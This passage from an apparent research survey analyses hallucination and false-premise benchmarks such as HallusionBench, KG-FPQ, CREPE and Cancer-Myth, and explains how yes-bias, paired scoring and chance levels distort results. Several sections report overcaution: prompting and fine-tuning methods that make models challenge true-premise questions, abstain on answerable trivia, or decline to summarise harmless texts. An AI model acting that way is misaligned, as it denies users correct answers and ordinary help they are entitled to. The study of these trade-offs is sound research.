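Groups in HallusionBench vary in size, averaging about 2.5 versions per question. In Guan and colleagues' results, random answers scored 15.6 percent across images. Every group in VideoHallucer is a pair, so random answers would score 25 percent. A score of 30 percent is therefore nearly twice the random level on HallusionBench but slightly above it on VideoHallucer.

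One way to adjust for this is to compute (score − chance) / (100 − chance), which turns the two scores of 30 into about 17 and 7. This removes the advantage of smaller groups, but it can't show whether one test has harder questions than the other.

### Results from 2023 and since

The original results cover 15 models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows a selection, graded by GPT-4. Human graders scored GPT-4V slightly higher, at 31.4 percent across images.

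| Model | Per question | Per figure | Across images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 65.3 | 39.9 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3 | 56.9 | 28.6 | 21.8 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 48.1 | 20.5 | 15.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.9 | 24.9 | 10.6 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 36.9 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Random answers | 46.0 | 18.2 | 15.6 |

Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than random guessing when asked the same question about different versions of an image. Random guesses vary between versions and are sometimes right by luck, while a model with a strong language prior or yes-bias gives the same answer each time and fails. GPT-4V got 76 percent of the easy questions right but only 38 percent of the hard ones, which use edited images.

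A model can also answer wrongly about an edited image because it misreads the image. Guan and colleagues sorted the failures by comparing a model's replies to two versions of a question. If the model was right about the original and gave the same reply to the edited version, they attributed the failure to its prior knowledge. By their rules, prior knowledge explained 22 percent of GPT-4V's failures and misreading the image explained 46 percent, with the rest mixed or uncertain. The 22 percent may be too high, because a model that overlooks a slightly lengthened line will also repeat its earlier answer.

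Later studies often use only the 951 questions that come with an image, as *DreamRealm* (2026) does. This removes the no-image control and the credit for admitting uncertainty. Scores on this smaller set can't be compared directly with those from 2023. For example, if GPT-4V got all 178 no-image questions right, its overall score of 65.3 percent would drop to 58.8 percent on the questions with images.

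The correct answer to 42.2 percent of the 951 questions is "yes", so a program that always answers "no" would score 57.8 percent. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 69.1 percent in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026). Scores seem to depend heavily on set-up, since a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT scored 47.6 percent in that study but 33.0 percent in *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026). These results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

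### Fewer "yes" answers, but little better judgment

Chan and colleagues tried to reduce yes-bias by changing how a model uses its input. Each layer of a language model assigns attention weights, which determine how much each piece of the input affects the result. Much of the weight often goes to the start marker and general instructions before the image, even though they contain no information about the particular question. In the last quarter of the layers, they set the weights on this material to zero and divided the freed attention between the image and the question. They did not change the prompt or retrain the model.

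| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers on HallusionBench (42.2% would be correct) | 87.2 | 61.5 |
| Accuracy per question | 47.6 | 52.9 |
| Paired accuracy | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Accuracy on MME, another yes/no image test | 75.7 | 40.6 |

The "yes" rate fell by 26 points, but paired accuracy rose by only 4. The published figures are enough to work out why, assuming that every reply was "yes" or "no". Let a be the accuracy, y the share of "yes" replies and t the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". The share of all replies that are correct "yes" answers is then

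(a + y − (1 − t)) / 2

Correct "yes" answers fell from 38.5 percent of all replies before the change to 28.3 percent afterward, or from 91 to 67 percent of the questions whose correct answer is "yes". Accuracy on the questions whose correct answer is "no" rose from 16 to 43 percent, a gain of 27 points against the 24 lost on the "yes" questions. The model said "yes" more often when that was right than when it was wrong, but the gap grew only from 7 to 10 points. Its overall accuracy after the change, 52.9 percent, was still below what a program that always says "no" would get.

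The loss was much larger on MME, where the score fell to 40.6. Half of MME's correct answers are "yes", so a score that far below 50 suggests that many replies were neither "yes" nor "no". Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to MME's questions, many of which are about the type of scene or artwork in a picture. An overall impression is often enough to answer these, while HallusionBench depends on small details. They think the attention they removed helps the model form such impressions.

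The method works better on some models than others. In the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, it nearly doubled paired accuracy on HallusionBench, from 9.8 to 19.1 percent, but lowered the MME score by about 6 points. In the 13-billion-parameter version, paired accuracy hardly changed, and in Qwen2-VL-7B, per-question accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

### Other ways to alter the evidence

HallusionBench relies on hand-edited images, but image generators can now make similar changes automatically. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took POPE questions about objects present in the image and used Gemini 3 to replace each object with an unrelated one. The correct answer changed from "yes" to "no", but the six models they tested still answered "yes" 27 to 63 percent of the time. Larger size did not help Qwen3-VL, whose 32-billion-parameter version answered "yes" in 35 percent of cases,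 compared with 27 percent for the 4-billion-parameter version.

Covering the object with a black patch is a weaker test. A patch that follows the object's outline still shows its shape, and the surroundings may also suggest what was there. A model that answers "yes" to a question about a chair may be making a reasonable guess from a chair-shaped patch beside a table.

Lan and colleagues also let models choose "unknown". With no image, six of the seven models never chose it, and the seventh did so 11 percent of the time. Two of those six chose it in about 80 percent of cases when the image was mostly random noise, so they were able to use the option. HallusionBench gives credit for admitting uncertainty when the image is missing.

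When a prompt contains a false statement, a wrong answer may come from the prompt rather than the model's prior knowledge. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using questions where each source leads to a different answer. Suppose a picture shows a drone with eight propellers, the prompt mentions six, and most drones have four. A model that answers "six" has followed the prompt, and one that answers "four" has probably followed its prior knowledge. The benchmark counts a question only if the model first gives the usual answer both with an ordinary picture and with no picture.

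All eleven open models followed prior knowledge more often than the false prompt. The best, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, chose what the picture showed in 80 percent of cases, the usual answer in 18 percent and the prompt's answer in 2 percent. For the weakest, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the shares were 18, 43 and 40 percent. The two checks don't establish that a model can read the unusual picture when nothing misleads it, so some errors attributed to prior knowledge may be failures to count the propellers.

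Generated videos allow further controls because two clips can share nearly the same background while different things happen in the foreground. A model can't tell these clips apart by their setting, and if it gives the same account of both, a difference in background can't be the cause.

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, kept the prompt and replaced the video. The prompt listed the steps of a recipe in their usual order, with a question about which step came first or last, or what order they appeared in. The video showed the steps in a different order, showed something unrelated, or was entirely black. In the last two cases, the model should have said that the action wasn't there or that the video was blank.

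| Model | Reordered video | Unrelated video | Black video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.9 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 72.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5 | 27.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 14.9 |

For each model, between 56 and 70 percent of the wrong answers were the ones that the text made most likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano failed in opposite ways, so testing with only one kind of altered video would have given misleading results for both. The black videos would also reward a model that always reports a blank screen.

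Sethuraman and colleagues then measured how much the video affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's probabilities for the next word. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Replacing the real video with a blank one gave a divergence of 4.27 with a neutral question, but only 0.48 with a prompt that listed the recipe steps. The model can evidently respond to what a video shows, but does so much less when the prompt seems to contain the answer.

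### Yes/no or multiple choice

The form of a question can bias a result even if the evidence stays the same. Chan and colleagues compared the yes/no and A/B questions in NaturalBench, an image benchmark. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a paired accuracy of 21.6 percent on the yes/no questions and 39.5 percent on the A/B questions, although random guessing would give 25 percent on both. Moving attention away from the general instructions raised the yes/no score by 13 points and the A/B score by only 2, so the method mostly changed how readily the model answered "yes".

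In one case, Chan and colleagues showed the original and altered models a pizza topped with strawberries and asked whether the scene was normal. The original model said yes and the altered one said no, but both explained that strawberries were not a typical topping. A test that records only the first word would count this as a corrected hallucination.

The difference can be larger for videos. When asked to recognize an action that closely resembles another, six of ten models from 2024 or earlier scored at least 20 points higher on multiple-choice questions than on yes/no questions about the same action. The difference for GPT-4o was about 10 points. The multiple-choice questions listed the true action next to the similar one, so a model could compare them and pick the better match. A yes/no question required it to decide whether a single description was close enough. Multiple choice reduces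 yes-bias, but it makes the task easier, and users rarely provide the correct answer as one of the options.

### False details in longer questions

A yes/no question becomes harder when the false part is a small detail in a mostly accurate description. Xiao and colleagues tested this with questions at seven levels of detail, where the correct answer is always "no". Questions at the first level ask about a single object that isn't in the picture. Those at later levels describe objects, their attributes and their relationships, with one false detail among the true ones.

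The open model InternVL3.5-14B wrongly answered "yes" about 20 percent of the time at the first level and about 80 percent at the last three. On a second, larger set of images, false "yes" answers rose from about 42 to 85 percent. A test limited to single objects, such as POPE, would miss most of these errors. But the experiment includes no true descriptions, so it doesn't measure whether the model still recognizes an accurate description of the same length.

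The FINER benchmarks pair each false question with a true one and offer five answers to each. If a picture shows a cat and a door frame, the true question is whether the model can see both. The false one replaces the door frame with a pillar, and the correct answer is "No, but I can see cat and door frame". The other options name different wrong objects, so the model has to identify the mistake rather than just object. Random guessing gets both questions right 4 percent of the time (1/5 × 1/5).

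| Paired accuracy on the smaller FINER benchmark | Several objects | Several attributes | Several relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 74.5 | 68.1 | 47.0 | 21.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 77.8 | 78.1 | 66.8 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 58.2 |

The "what" questions are false-premise questions in the narrower sense used for FalseQA. They give an object a false attribute and then ask something else about it, so the model has to notice the mistake without being asked. All three models did worst on these questions, though paired accuracy alone can't show whether they accepted false details or rejected true ones.

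## KG-FPQ: checking knowledge before asking the false-premise question

A model may accept a false premise because it lacks the knowledge that contradicts it. To rule this out, *KG-FPQ* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) first asked each model to confirm the true version of a fact, and asked about a false version only if the model answered "yes". The benchmark contains about 178,000 false-premise questions, all in text, so a model has to rely on what it learned in training.

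The questions come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. One entry gives John Lennon's place of death as New York City, and replacing the object with Liverpool makes it false. A model then goes through up to three steps:

1. It answers "Did John Lennon die in New York City?" three times, and the majority answer counts. If that answer is "no", the test drops this fact.
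2. If it is "yes", the model answers "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?", where the correct answer is "no".
3. It also answers "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" in up to three sentences. A correct reply rejects the premise.

Zhu and colleagues made six false versions of each of 14,860 facts about art, people and places. In a fact linking John Lennon to New York, for example, Liverpool is a plausible replacement for New York because it is also a city and the knowledge graph links it directly to Lennon. The *Mona Lisa* is easier to recognize as false because it is not a place and has no close link to him. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the true questions, a program swapped in the false objects, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

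For the free-text task, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to judge whether a false premise had misled the tested model. The training data included about 15,000 human-labeled replies from the tested models. The judge's verdicts matched human labels on 93 percent of a separate set of 6,300 replies. Its training data covered as many of the benchmark's questions as possible, so it may be less accurate on other questions. A reply it marks as correct can still contain another false statement.

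The ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. On art facts with the Liverpool type of replacement, the eight open models averaged 66 percent on yes/no questions and 48 percent in free text. With the *Mona Lisa* type, the averages were 86 and 55 percent. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that newer models easily handle the simpler false-premise questions of earlier datasets.

Swapping objects can also produce a statement that is true but missing from the graph, since a film has many cast members and a person can have several occupations. *MultiHoax* makes a related criticism of another dataset, where swapped entities leave it unclear whether a premise is false or just impossible to verify.

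### What the score measures

Let b be base accuracy, here the share of true questions to which the model says "yes". Let c be its accuracy on the false questions that follow. Out of N facts, bN pass the check, and the model rejects the false version of c × bN of them. Those are the facts for which it got both questions right, so joint accuracy, the measure used in VideoHallucer, is

j = b × c, and therefore c = j / b

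KG-FPQ's main score is c, the probability that a model answers the false question correctly given that it answered the true one correctly. The table compares c with the other two scores for art facts and the Liverpool type of replacement. The last column gives c for a model that answers "yes" at random, regardless of the question, as often as the real model did on true questions. Such a model answers the true question correctly with probability b and rejects the false version with probability 1 − b, so its c is 1 − b.

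| Model | Passed the check (b) | Rejected the false version after passing (c) | Both right (j) | c from guessing (1 − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 19.1 | 87.6 | 16.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4 | 64.9 | 87.4 | 56.7 | 35.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 59.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 56.3 | 80.6 | 45.4 | 43.7 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 90.2 | 41.4 | 37.3 | 9.8 |

Llama2-13B has the highest conditional score of all ten models and the lowest joint accuracy. It passed the knowledge check on only about 950 of the 4,969 art facts, compared with about 3,200 for GPT-4. A model that passes the check on few facts can therefore still score well on those facts. The models also answered different sets of false-premise questions, and the facts on which a weak model passes may be the easiest.

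Even the 19 percent may overstate the model's knowledge here. Llama2-13B answered "no" to four out of five true questions, and answering "no" that often at random would give a conditional score of 81 percent. Its actual score was less than 7 points higher. It did better with easier replacements, rejecting 98.8 percent of the *Mona Lisa* type, so its answers were not simply random.

A model with the opposite bias, one that always says "yes", passes every check without any knowledge and then accepts every false version. Its conditional score of zero is fair, but the check is supposed to exclude errors caused by ignorance and excludes none of them here. Baichuan2-13B confirmed 90 percent of the true facts and accepted well over half of the false ones, so some of its passes probably came from a bias toward "yes".

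Zhu and colleagues noticed that these models favored one answer, even when asked three times. This bias weakens one of their conclusions. They found that the models confirmed true facts most often when the subject was people, but rejected false ones most often when it was places, and concluded that knowing a subject better doesn't make a model more resistant. A bias toward "yes" could produce some of this pattern by itself, because it makes a model confirm more true facts and reject fewer false ones.

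A stricter check would ask where Lennon died and require the model to produce the answer, much as Simhi and colleagues did when they asked each question six times. Scoring free-text answers to true-premise questions would also help. KG-FPQ includes these questions, but the procedure uses only the yes/no versions as a check. A model that confirmed the true fact and then objected to every free-text question would score 100 percent on the free-text task, even if it would also object to "Where in New York City did John Lennon die?"

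Researchers have since used such questions to test methods that check the premise before a model answers. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) reuses the art questions from KG-FPQ, and the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues includes another set of true and false questions built from a knowledge graph.

### Knowing an answer and doubting a question

A model that passes a knowledge check may still not use the fact when a question assumes the opposite. Wagner separates judging whether an answer will be right from judging whether the question can be answered at all. As described earlier, a model's confidence in its own words helps with the first judgment but hardly at all with the second.

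Wagner also asked models directly whether questions were sound, using 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen false-premise question as less sound than a randomly chosen sound one. Four of the five models had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. The fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 0.43 and labeled nearly every question sound.

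AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the questions, while accuracy also depends on how readily it objects. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average rating of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84, so it called most of both groups sound. Its AUROC could still have been perfect if it had rated every false-premise question slightly lower than every sound one. The low AUROC scores therefore mean that the models could not tell the two groups apart well, and telling them to object more often can't fix that.

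Wagner's next experiment confirms this. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B challenged none of 120 false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74 percent of the false premises, but also 57 percent of the sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76 percent of the false-premise questions and 78 percent of the sound ones.

Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing a question, did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78. When Wagner used one to decide which questions Llama should check, the model challenged 42 percent of the false premises and 14 percent of the sound questions. At CREPE's natural rate of false premises, about a quarter, half of Llama's challenges would still be to sound questions, compared with 70 percent if it checked every question. A challenge can also contain a wrong correction.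 Even when Llama was told to check every question, an automatic comparison with CREPE's reference corrections confirmed that it correctly challenged only 47 percent of the false premises.

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) reports a much clearer signal for math and code prompts that have no valid answer. For example, the cotangent of −540 degrees is undefined, but models sometimes answer "0". In 11 models with up to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations separated impossible prompts from answerable ones before the model had written anything, with an average AUROC of 0.939, but the models often answered the impossible prompts anyway.

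Du and Hu compared this direction with the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. The cosine of the angle between the two averaged 0.087, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. They conclude that a model can detect that a question is impossible without triggering its trained habit of refusing. Artificially strengthening the signal changed the models' behavior, but it could also cause over-refusal. At the strongest setting, Mistral-7B treated as invalid 35 percent of the answerable code prompts it had previously handled normally.

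False-premise questions were only a side test in that study. They may be harder to detect than impossible math problems, because Wagner's signal was much weaker for real users' questions.

### Asking about a fact or assuming it

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested how the wording of a falsehood affects Minerva-7B, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English. They presented a false version of each of 25 facts in five ways. One was a question that presupposed the falsehood, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France. The other four stated the falsehood more openly, for example by citing an invented source or saying that everyone agrees, and then asked for the truth.

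| How the prompt presents the falsehood | Wrong answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Presupposes it | 18 |
| Appeals to consensus | 4 |
| Cites an invented source | 3 |
| States a false premise | 3 |
| Asks a leading question | 1 |

Using the same facts in all five versions controls for their difficulty. Davide and Collovà describe the question as identical in every version, but most of the presupposed versions ask about something other than the disputed fact, such as the population of London. The other versions ask for the disputed fact itself, which invites a correction. The 18 errors therefore reflect both the presupposition and the lack of an invitation to correct it. The result is still useful because users with a mistaken belief rarely ask about the belief itself.

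The model answered all 20 control questions with true premises correctly, so it was not resisting falsehoods by objecting to everything. With so few controls, though, moderate over-refusal could go unnoticed. A model that wrongly objected to 14 percent of true-premise questions would still answer all 20 correctly about 5 percent of the time.

Across the five versions there were 29 errors. In 25 of them, the right answer was among the ten most strongly represented words at some point in the model's later layers. Davide and Collovà then removed the direction representing the false word and had the model answer again. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made 3 worse, while removing a random direction corrected none. At least some of the errors were therefore not due to missing knowledge, which a "yes" to a true question can't establish.

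*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses things that don't exist, so there is no true version for a model to know. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names and terms into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search on a sample suggested that 4.6 percent do exist, but removing these did not change the findings. Any reply that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination.

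The models did much better when asked whether something exists than when the question assumed that it does. The table gives hallucination rates, in percent, for about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
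| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 11 | 6 | 7 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, gave a meaning for 42 percent of the invented terms, compared with 37 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It would appear to make this mistake rarely if it were only asked whether the terms exist. These models answered without searching the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain correctly, probably because a search for an invented name finds nothing.

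The small Llama and Qwen models have far lower hallucination rates than Gemini, but this may be partly because they tend to decline questions of any kind. Jung and Gonen also asked several models about common things that exist, and the models that abstained most on invented names, including these two, tended to abstain more on real ones. The same Llama model also declined most of the answerable questions in HalluLens.

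This control counts abstentions, not correct answers, so it doesn't measure base accuracy. Some abstentions are also reasonable, because an ordinary scientific term may have no clear place of origin.

In a sample of 64 replies counted as abstentions, 17 percent still contained a false claim about something related. Mistral 7B, for instance, said the Delta Air train crash was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

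### What a refusal rate leaves out

The on-device audit *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* has the same gap in its controls. It tested a model with about 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers. The model accepted most false premises and refused almost none of the answerable questions. The low refusal rate shows that the model was willing to answer, but not whether its answers were correct. On a separate set of general-knowledge questions, 68 percent of the model's answers were both wrong and highly confident.

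Refusals also depended on the task. The same model declined to summarize 18 percent of 310 harmless texts, while three other small models declined none. A control of only short factual questions would have missed these refusals.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* also tests a remedy that needs no access to the model's internals. The model answers each question five times and abstains if its answers disagree too much. On 76 false-premise questions, this cut the share of invented answers from 75 to 2.6 percent. The effect on 103 ordinary trivia questions shows what it cost:

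| Trivia questions (103) | One answer | Five answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong | 59 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 74 |

Among the questions the model answered, the share it got right nearly doubled, from 43 to 83 percent. But base accuracy fell from 43 to 23 percent, because the model now abstained on a net 20 questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. In return, it avoided 54 wrong answers. That trade may be good for medical questions but poor for trivia, and the rise to 83 percent alone doesn't show the loss in base accuracy.

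### Quantum-Audit: two sets that may not be equally hard

*Quantum-Audit* (Afane, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 350 open-ended questions about quantum computing and 350 questions with false premises. GPT-5.2 Pro got 81.4 percent of the open-ended questions right but only 64.9 percent of the false-premise questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.7 and 65.7 percent. All nine models did worse on the false-premise set, by 8 to 17 points. Afane and colleagues take this to mean that models often accept faulty assumptions instead of questioning them.

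That may be so, but the gap could have another cause. In KG-FPQ, the true and false questions concern the same fact. Afane and colleagues don't describe pairing their questions this way, or matching the two sets by topic or difficulty. Topic alone can make a large difference. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93 percent on basic concepts and 73 percent on quantum security, a wider gap than the one between the open-ended and false-premise sets. If the false-premise set contained more questions on obscure topics, scores would fall even if the models handled true and false premises equally well.

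The two published examples require very different knowledge. One assumes that Shor's algorithm, a well-known method for factoring numbers, gives an exponential speedup on all NP-complete problems, a class of hard computing problems. The other assumes that dynamical decoupling is the main defense against "QubitHammer" attacks, but this technique doesn't work against them. A model that has never learned about these attacks can't correct the premise, however carefully it checks the question.

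Dividing 64.9 by 81.4 also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 Pro catches 80 percent of false premises when it has the relevant knowledge, because the formula c = j / b needs joint accuracy, which can't be measured with unpaired questions. To find out how much of the gap comes from the false premises, one could write an answerable version of each of the 350 questions, correcting only the premise, and ask the same models both versions.

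## A 2026 comparison of methods for catching false premises

Researchers have proposed many methods for making a model notice false premises. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind VideoHallucer) tested ten ways of answering on both false-premise and true-premise questions. In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false premises did worse on true ones. They concluded that simply asking the model the question works best for a realistic mix of questions. That conclusion depends on how common false premises are and how much each kind of mistake harms the user.

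### Four sets of questions

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Example of a false premise | Test questions (false / true premises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (QA)² | Search-engine queries | The Titanic came from a Southampton shipyard | 283 / 283 |
| CREPE | A Reddit forum | Power plants store electric current | 751 / 2,253 |
| Syn-QA² | Templates filled from a knowledge graph | Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe | 300 / 300 |
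| Cancer-Myth | Language models, with checks by physicians | Advanced lymphoma is untreatable | 100 / 100 |

Syn-QA² works much like KG-FPQ, in that each false-premise question has a counterpart that differs in one name.

*Cancer-Myth* has the most unusual true-premise questions, because they were written to contain false premises. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models write patient questions that assume them. They kept a question only if a model then failed to correct its premise. Physicians reviewed 888 of these questions and confirmed 585 as false-premise questions. They found no false premise in another 150, which became the benchmark's true-premise questions.

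A language model therefore wrote each of the 150 questions to contain a falsehood, and another model judged that the falsehood had gone uncorrected. These questions are much harder to tell apart from false-premise questions than a typical patient's question would be, so a method that challenges many of them might do less damage in ordinary use. The false-premise questions are also hard. GPT-5, the best of the 17 models that Zhu and colleagues tested, fully corrected 42 percent of the false premises.

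### From a warning to a fact-checker

The baseline is direct answering, where the prompt does not mention premises. The simplest change is to add a warning to look for errors in the question first. In premise identification, the model decides whether the question contains a false assumption, then either explains the mistake or answers normally.

A larger group of methods splits the question into its premises and checks each one. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* Their system turns the title question into the statement that some linguist invented the lightbulb, then looks for support in a Wikipedia article. If it finds none, it replies that it could not verify the statement.

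Wang and colleagues' version of the method has no such middle option. The fact-checker must reply "true" or "false", and the final prompt tells the model to correct every premise marked "false". The model may therefore correct a premise that the checker merely could not confirm. Of two variants, one first rewrites the question as a statement, and the other, *PreWoMe* (2023), has the model comment on the premises and plan its answer. The PreWoMe evaluation on (QA)² used only the half with false premises.

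GEPA is a program that improves a prompt by having a language model repeatedly rewrite it and keeping the versions that score best on sample questions. Wang and colleagues ran it once with false-premise questions alone and once with both kinds.

The last two methods change the model itself. One disables particular attention heads. The other fine-tunes the model on false-premise questions mixed with ordinary ones, following the procedure Hu and colleagues developed for FalseQA.

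The main model was Gemini 3 Flash, and the other four were open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026. Wang and colleagues optimized prompts only for Gemini and Gemma 4 because of the cost, and fine-tuned only Qwen2.5-7B because their resources were limited.

### A grade that ignores whether the answer is correct

Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies on a scale from 1 to 5. On a false-premise question, a reply gets 5 for identifying the false premise and explaining why it is wrong, and 1 for ignoring or reinforcing it. On a true-premise question, a reply gets 5 for treating the question as normal and 1 for claiming that something in it is false. Wang and colleagues left unreadable replies out of the averages.

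The grader has no reference answer for the true-premise questions and is instructed to disregard helpfulness. A reply that confidently gives the wrong year for the sinking of the Titanic still earns a 5. The score therefore measures how often a model avoids wrongly correcting the user, which is one form of over-refusal. It does not measure base accuracy, although the study presents its results as being about general question answering.

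Zhu and colleagues did measure some of the cost in correct answers. They used GEPA to write a cautious prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raised the share of false premises it corrected from 41 to 88 percent. The share of true-premise questions it handled properly fell from 96 to 68 percent, and its accuracy on five standard medical benchmarks dropped by between 4 and 10 points. Caution thus cost correct answers as well as causing needless objections. (Their abstract gives 80 percent for corrections and 41 percent for false alarms, but no single model has both figures in the detailed results.)

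To check Gemini's grading, three graduate students graded about 150 replies from the three non-medical benchmarks. Gemini's grades matched the average of two students' grades at least as well as the third student's did. This supports Gemini's grades on those benchmarks, but nobody ran the same check on Cancer-Myth, which requires medical expertise.

### More corrections, more false alarms

The table gives results for Gemini 3 Flash without retrieved passages. "Corrected" is the percentage of false-premise questions graded 5, and "challenged" is the percentage of true-premise questions graded 1 or 2.

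| Method | Cancer-Myth: corrected | Cancer-Myth: challenged | CREPE: corrected | CREPE: challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 29 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Prompt optimized on both kinds | 50 | 3 | 81 | 11 |
| Warning in the prompt | 54 | 27 | 56 | 5 |
| Decompose, then fact-check | 57 | 32 | 70 | 4 |
| PreWoMe | 87 | 38 | 71 | 2 |
| Premise identification | 92 | 95 | 81 | 60 |
| Prompt optimized on false premises only | 97 | 75 | 81 | 14 |

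On Cancer-Myth, premise identification looks excellent if one counts only corrections, but models using it also challenged nearly every question whose premise was true. Three of the open models (Qwen, Gemma and OLMo) challenged all of them. The trade-off between correcting false premises and challenging true ones is weaker on CREPE, where fact-checking changed little in either direction and the warning led to fewer corrections than direct answering.

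Changing the evidence could move a single method from one end of the trade-off to the other. With four retrieved passages, premise identification on Cancer-Myth corrected 48 percent of false premises and challenged 30 percent of true-premise questions. With web search, it corrected 28 percent and challenged 1 percent, almost the same as direct answering.

The prompt optimized on both kinds of question is a partial exception. On Cancer-Myth, it corrected 21 more false premises per hundred than direct answering and challenged only 3 more true-premise questions. It did less well elsewhere. On Syn-QA², corrections rose from 76 to 94 percent, but challenges to true-premise questions rose from 8 to 28 percent.

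Fine-tuning had the worst side effect. After training on Cancer-Myth, Qwen2.5-7B challenged every true-premise question in the test. It may have learned that any question about cancer contains a mistake, because its true-premise training questions came from a general science dataset. Wang and colleagues used that dataset because Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its own true-premise questions. On CREPE, where both kinds of training question came from the same forum, fine-tuning caused few false alarms but reduced the correction rate from 20 to 13 percent.

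Disabling attention heads did little on Cancer-Myth, where none of the open models corrected more than 7 percent of false premises with this method. The heads came from an earlier study of questions about movies, and a new search might have found more suitable ones.

To summarize each method in one number, Wang and colleagues weighted the two average grades by their estimate that 13 percent of real questions have a false premise:

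overall score = 0.13 × (false-premise grade) + 0.87 × (true-premise grade)

A model that accepts every premise gets 1 on false-premise questions and 5 on true-premise ones, for an overall score of 4.48. A model that perfectly corrects every false premise but also objects to every true one gets 1.52. Because true-premise questions count for much more, the overall score strongly favors direct answering, which scored best overall. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini's prompt optimized on both kinds of question matched direct answering, with each averaging about 4.65 across evidence settings.

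### Why the fact-checkers reject true premises

A method that splits a question into premises can fail by extracting the wrong premises or by misjudging them. To test the judging separately, Wang and colleagues gave the fact-checkers premises that people had written out or that came directly from the knowledge graph. Without passages, Gemini correctly judged 93 of 100 false premises in Cancer-Myth but only 38 of 116 true ones. It did much better on Syn-QA². The table shows the percentages of true and false premises it judged correctly.

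| Evidence for Gemini 3 Flash | Cancer-Myth: false | Cancer-Myth: true | Syn-QA²: false | Syn-QA²: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 33 | 92 | 74 |
| None, with reasoning | 98 | 22 | 92 | 72 |
| Four passages | 95 | 27 | 95 | 68 |
| Four passages, with reasoning | 96 | 17 | 96 | 53 |
| All passages | 98 | 25 | 95 | 66 |
| All passages, with reasoning | 96 | 13 | 97 | 51 |
| Web search | 96 | 31 | 94 | 76 |
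| Web search, with reasoning | 98 | 21 | 94 | 76 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers tend to reject whatever they cannot confirm. Retrieved passages often don't mention a true premise, which may be why retrieval made Gemini reject more true premises. Web search avoided most of these added rejections but gave little or no improvement over using no evidence. Reasoning usually made Gemini stricter, especially when it also had passages.

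Retrieval helped the small models more. On Syn-QA², four passages raised the share of true premises that each of the four models accepted, from 23 to 44 percent for Llama-3-8B. On Cancer-Myth, only Llama improved. When Gemma received all the passages there, it accepted 37 percent of true premises instead of 23 percent, but it also accepted 39 percent of false ones, so it could no longer tell the two apart.

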